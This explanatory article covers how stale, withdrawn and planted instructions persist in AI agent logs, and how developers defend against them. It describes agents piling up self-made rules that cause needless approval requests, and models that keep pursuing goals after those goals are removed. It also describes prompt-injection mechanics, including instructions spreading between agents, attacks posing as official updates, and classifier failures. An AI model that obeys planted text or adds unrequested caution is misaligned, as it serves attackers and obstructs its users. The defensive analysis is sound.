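Pinning protects a rule from compaction, but it can also preserve a rule that the user has withdrawn. An ordinary log has the same problem, because the client stores each instruction as text and leaves it in place. Nothing in the text reliably shows that an instruction has been withdrawn, that it applied only to an earlier step, or that it came from someone with no authority over the agent.

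The table shows four entries from the log of an imaginary office agent.

| Role label | Text | What a well-informed person would know |
|---|---|---|
| user | "Write the weekly report in French." | The user changes this later |
| user | "Leave the customer database alone while the backup runs." | The backup has finished |
| tool | A web page containing an order addressed to AI agents | A stranger wrote the order |
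| user | "English for the report, please." | This is current |

The model's input contains the first two columns, and the model has to infer the third. The two messages about the report have the same label, so only their order shows which one applies. No later message contradicts the instruction about the database, because nobody told the agent that the backup had finished. The web page has a different label, but the model reads the whole log as one sequence of tokens and may still follow the stranger's instruction.

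### When the user changes the request

Zhang and colleagues, who found that neutral extra messages do little harm, designed their experiment to study outdated instructions. They treat a request as a set of goals, *G*, which the user can change in three ways.

| Change | New set of goals |
|---|---|
| Add goal *g* | *G* ∪ {*g*} |
| Delete goal *g* | *G* ∖ {*g*} |
| Replace *g* with *g′* | (*G* ∖ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*} |

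Suppose a user asks for a program in Java that sorts a list of sales by date and skips refunds. The user then asks for Python instead, and later decides not to skip the refunds. The set of current goals now contains two items, Python and sorting by date. The log still contains all five statements, including the two that no longer apply, because cancelling a goal adds a statement to the log without removing the old one.

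The researchers took tasks with existing grading methods, such as programming, maths and database queries, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash play the user. This simulated user may give a plausible but wrong value and correct it later, or state a constraint and then withdraw it. They kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without restating the request.

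The table shows how often eight models earned full marks on 125 tasks. With few changes, the user introduces at most one wrong value per goal and one constraint that they later withdraw. With many changes, the limit is five of each.

| Model | Final request in one message | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |
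| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 23% |

The first column understates how well the models did, because 42 of the tasks were table captions and summaries, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks, even from a single message. On the other 83 tasks, its success rate fell from 95% to 40%.

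These rates don't show how often an agent followed the old instruction, because an agent can fail for other reasons. When the researchers read transcripts in which the user had deleted a goal, they found that agents often left it out of the answer. In tasks that required calling a tool, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field, so the agent had noticed the change.

Outdated instructions may have had no effect in maths. Qwen3.5-122B solved 95% of the 21 problems when each was given in a single message. It solved 67% when the user kept changing the request, and the same share when the user gave the whole problem first and then sent only neutral messages. On database queries, the neutral messages did not lower the score, but the changes lowered it by 38 points.

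Restating the request at the end can hide the harm done by outdated instructions. In simulated deliveries, shop visits and travel bookings, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the request never changed, 0.594 when it changed, and 0.720 when it changed but the user restated the final version at the end. The model completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three cases, so the scores differed only because of how much it got right on the tasks it didn't complete perfectly.

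### Keeping a list of what still applies

Zhang and colleagues' repair method, StateForge, keeps a list of the user's current requirements outside the log. After each user message, a model called the tracker updates the list and removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement. For example, if the agent chose a Java library because the user wanted Java, and the user then drops that requirement, the tracker removes the choice of library too. The client inserts the list between the old log and the newest message, so the cache for the old log can still be used. A final check compares the format of the answer with the user's requirements and can have the model try again.

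The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's average scores on the 125 tasks.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |
| Changing conversation | 0.367 |
| The same, with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The same, with compaction | 0.392 |
| The same, with StateForge | 0.467 |
| The same, with a perfect list of requirements | 0.549 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. A summary recovered little of it, presumably because a summary can preserve both the old value and the new one, along with plans based on the old value.

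In the last row, the model recovered less than half of the loss even with a correct and complete list at the end of the log. Similarly, GPT-4o recovered about half when the user recapped a split instruction. In both cases, the log ended with a full statement of what the user wanted but still contained the model's earlier work. Starting a new log from the list would remove that work, along with anything useful the agent had found.

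There is little evidence that the tracker itself is needed. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap with the same number of model calls scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. Scores also varied between parts of the study. In the comparison with neutral messages, the same model without help scored 0.469 on changing conversations, about what it scored elsewhere with StateForge.

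A poor list can do harm. In the second run, a tracker with 2 billion parameters lowered the score to 0.156, while one with 9 billion did about as well as the full-sized model. A developer can probably use a small, cheap model for this job, but not the smallest without extra training.

### Caution that piles up

Rules can also remain after they stop being useful if nobody contradicts them. In its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic warns that caution can build up, leading agents to ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. It suggests, among other changes, removing lines from the system prompt and from "the notes and rules your agents carry".

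A likely cause is that agents add rules after mistakes but have no similar occasion to remove them. Summer Yue's agent, for example, saved a rule against bulk email operations without explicit approval after it deleted the emails. The rule was reasonable then, but if Yue later asks the agent to archive 3,000 newsletters, it may stop to ask for permission she has just given. Suppose an agent has ten such rules, and each independently triggers an unnecessary question at 5% of steps. The agent would then interrupt its user unnecessarily at about 40% of steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

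Notes are most likely to cause this when they turn one incident into a permanent prohibition without recording why or for how long it should apply. In advice for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends storing one lesson per file, recording successful approaches as well as corrections, and including the reason each one mattered. An agent that knows the reason for a rule is more likely to recognise a case the rule was never meant for. Anthropic also tells developers to have the agent update existing notes instead of adding duplicates, and delete any that turn out to be wrong.

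Outdated notes can be hard to notice because a strong model often works around them. *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a personal agent whose files, after about ten months of use, contained notes about an old interface, a rule that no longer applied and a reference to a folder that no longer existed. Switching to Claude Fable 5 had made the agent faster and more reliable, so for weeks nothing seemed wrong. Jozefiak found the problems by reading the files line by line while the agent checked each statement against the system.

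Developers can probably delete more than they expect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But coding tests mostly score finished code, so they might not detect the loss of a rule that matters only once in a thousand sessions, such as one about deleting a customer's files.

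### Replacing an instruction without editing the past

Deleting a line from the system prompt works for new conversations, but in a running one it discards the cache and may fail the prefix check. Since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, developers have been able to append a new system message partway through a conversation instead.

Suppose the system prompt tells a coding agent to write its comments in French, and after 200 steps the company decides it wants English. The client adds the new instruction in a message labelled "system" after the newest user message or tool result. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, this message takes precedence over the original system prompt from that point on, and a later system message would take precedence over both. The system prompt and all later system messages take precedence over what the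 user writes.

If the log is 500,000 tokens long, editing the system prompt would force the server to process and store the whole log again, which would cost $5.00 at Fable 5.2's prices. If the client appends a message instead, the server reads the old log from the cache for $0.10 and processes only the new line. If the company changes its mind again, the client should append another message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, an earlier version of the guide, advises developers not to edit or remove such a message once they have sent it.

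However, the old rule and 200 steps of French comments remain in the input. The new rule has priority, but models also imitate their earlier replies. Some models in the investment simulation kept pursuing their old goal even after researchers removed it from the system prompt.

Anthropic recommends that the new message state what has changed, such as the remaining budget, instead of telling the model to ignore the user, because it trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in system messages.

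To revoke a permission, the client can append a block that withdraws a tool, and the server stops offering that tool to the model from then on. This is stronger than a message telling the model not to use the tool. The original list of tools stays the same, so the cache remains usable. An agent that loses its email tool this way may still be able to send email with another tool, such as a command line.

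System messages carry the authority of the application's operator, so the model treats any instructions they contain as the operator's own. Anthropic therefore warns developers never to put web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool output in system messages.

Clients may use a non-user message to pass on something the user typed while the agent was working, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore such a message when it directly follows a tool result. This is because Anthropic has trained these models to resist instructions planted in tool results, and they can mistake the genuine message for one. For these two models, the client should put the user's words in a user message instead.

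### Instructions planted by outsiders

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user or operator. An attacker only needs to put the text somewhere the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the agent's computer or system prompt.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the underlying weakness, the agent's failure to separate instructions from the material it should work on. Their survey lists it as the main mechanism behind prompt injection through outside content and behind jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules.

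A planted instruction stays in the log like any other text, so the client sends it again with every later request. An agent that ignores it while reading a web page still has it in its input 50 steps later, when the task may have changed and the instruction may look relevant. Compaction could remove the instruction, but if the summary lists it among the user's constraints, the agent loses the label that identified it as part of a web page.

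Newer models resist these attacks much better than older ones. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded in 0.41% of coding tests against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If these percentages are the chance of success for a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5 and over 98% of the time against Opus 4.8. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but a low rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

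### From one agent to the others

In a team, one agent can pass bad input on to another. Suppose a company has a reader agent that compares suppliers' websites and a buyer agent that places orders. If one supplier's page contains a planted instruction to favour its products, that instruction can influence the orders even though the buyer never visits the page, because the buyer acts on the reader's report.

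The instruction can gain authority as agents pass it on. In the reader's log, it is part of a tool result, which has the lowest rank in OpenAI's order of precedence. If the reader repeats the instruction in its findings, it becomes part of an assistant message, one rank higher. When the client delivers those findings to the buyer, it swaps the roles as usual, so the instruction becomes part of a user message, which ranks higher still. Every label correctly identifies the immediate sender, but the buyer's log no longer shows that a stranger wrote the instruction.

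A lead agent can also pass on planted instructions when it starts a subagent, if the part of its log or memory that it copies into the brief contains them.

How far an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read each message. Let *p* be the chance that an agent follows a planted instruction and repeats it, and *m* the number of other agents that read what it writes. Each affected agent then affects

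*R* = *p*·*m*

others on average. If *R* is below 1, the spread tends to die out, and if it is above 1, it can grow until most of the team has read the instruction. The table uses the two success rates from the coding tests as stand-ins for *p*. The second row uses the earlier example of a database in which each agent writes ten notes and other agents read each note twice on average.

| How the team shares text | Readers (*m*) | *R* at 0.41% | *R* at 2.09% |
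|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents with one log | 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 agents looking up notes in a database | 20 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 agents reading the same text | 999 | 4.1 | 20.9 |

The last row applies to a shared log and to any short text that every agent loads at startup, such as Cursor's field guide. A database lowers the average number of agents that read each note, but a note that answers a common question may still reach hundreds of them.

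This calculation is only a rough guide. The coding tests measured whether an attack on one agent succeeded, not whether that agent then passed the instruction on, which should happen less often. Copies of the same model also tend to react alike, so a text that works on one may work on most. This makes an outbreak in a team of identical agents less likely but larger when it happens.

Experiments on such spread go back at least to 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied prompt injections that copy themselves from one model to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also discusses two 2026 studies on the broader question of how harmful ideas or behaviour spread between agents. In one, Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risks easy to mitigate at present. In the other, Weckbecker and colleagues studied spread through subliminal associations, where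 the text contains no open instruction, so a filter that searches messages for suspicious instructions would probably miss them.

The article concludes that large groups of agents should be monitored by a different model from the one they run on, ideally from a different family, because their behaviour could change suddenly. If a planted text misleads every copy of a model, a copy used as the monitor would be misled too.

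### Training models to rank instructions

The most common defence is to train a model to prioritise some sources over others, as in OpenAI's ranking from system messages down to tool results. This can work well when two sources explicitly conflict. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, for example, always followed the system prompt over a user message that contradicted it. The improvement from 2.09% to 0.41% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably also reflects this kind of training, although the models differ in many other ways.

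Ranking can't help when an outdated instruction and the newer one come from the same source. If a user asks for French and later for English, both messages have the same rank. Ranking also doesn't help the buyer in the example, because the planted instruction reaches the buyer with a user's rank.

An attacker can also pose as a higher-ranking source. Some agents broke even pinned rules when a later message falsely claimed to be an official update. But strictly trained models such as Sonnet 5.5 may ignore genuine messages that appear in a suspicious place.

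### Marking where text came from

A client can reduce the first of these problems by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record attached to the text. In the example, it could deliver the reader's findings to the buyer as a tool result that names the source website. The planted instruction would then keep the lowest rank.

In the experiment with damaged handoff notes, a label alone was enough to stop forbidden actions, but nobody was trying to deceive the agent. An attacker can write planted text in an assistant's style, which can partly undo the label's intended effect.

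Marking also fails when an agent rewrites what it has read. If the reader follows the planted instruction and recommends the supplier in its own words, the client can correctly label the recommendation as coming from the reader, or as based on that website, but it can't identify which sentences the attacker influenced.

### Passing data instead of sentences

The reader could instead return a form with a few fixed fields, such as a product number, a price and a delivery date. Software checks that the price is a number and that the product is in the company's catalogue, and rejects everything else. An instruction can't pass through a field that accepts only numbers. Anthropic observes that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, so this restriction does little harm for simple requests.

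The form doesn't protect against false data. If the planted text persuades the reader to report a competitor's price as $900 instead of $90, the number still fits the form and the buyer chooses the wrong supplier. Many jobs also need at least one field for free text. An agent reviewing code has to explain what is wrong, and an agent researching a question has to report arguments as well as numbers.

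In ordinary handoffs, summaries with fixed fields lost or weakened far fewer rules than summaries of summaries did. But that test covered only accidental changes, and the fields could still contain sentences, so an attacker might still be able to plant instructions in them. Xu and colleagues found that, in work published from 2022 to 2025, defences built around the model itself were well established, while research on the risks of agents interacting was still largely exploratory.

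### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The remaining approach is to assume that some planted instructions will succeed and limit the damage they can do. The company could let the buyer order only from approved suppliers and require a person to sign off on any order above $500. The planted instruction could still lead the buyer to place many $499 orders with the supplier, but it couldn't make the buyer send money to anyone outside the approved list.

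Anthropic combined several such limits for the team of 1,000 agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin and colleagues report that a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each action afterwards. Everything the agents sent out of their virtual machines passed through one gateway. The agents had no internet access, so they could not read web pages during the run or send data to outsiders. The researchers stress that no single safeguard is enough.

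An incident in August 2026 illustrates why. Willison discusses an attack, analysed by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, on Claude Code in Auto Mode, in which a classifier decides which commands the agent may run. The classifier allowed a command that started malicious software. Claude then noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the software, but the classifier blocked the clean-up command. A check on individual commands can therefore allow a harmful command and also block the agent's attempt to correct that mistake.

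Willison agrees with Rehberger's conclusion that unattended coding agents should run inside a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. They should have restricted network access and no access to the user's home folder, passwords or cloud accounts. These limits hold even if both the model and the classifier fail, but they prevent agents from doing jobs that need that access, such as managing email.

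A sandbox around each agent doesn't stop a planted note from spreading through a shared store. In the Fermat project, the gateway had to pass requests between the agents and their common database for the team to work. The classifier checked commands and file edits, but a note can look harmless when one agent writes it and mislead another that reads it later. Deleting a planted note from the database is not enough, because copies remain in the log of every agent that read it and in every summary or note that repeated it.
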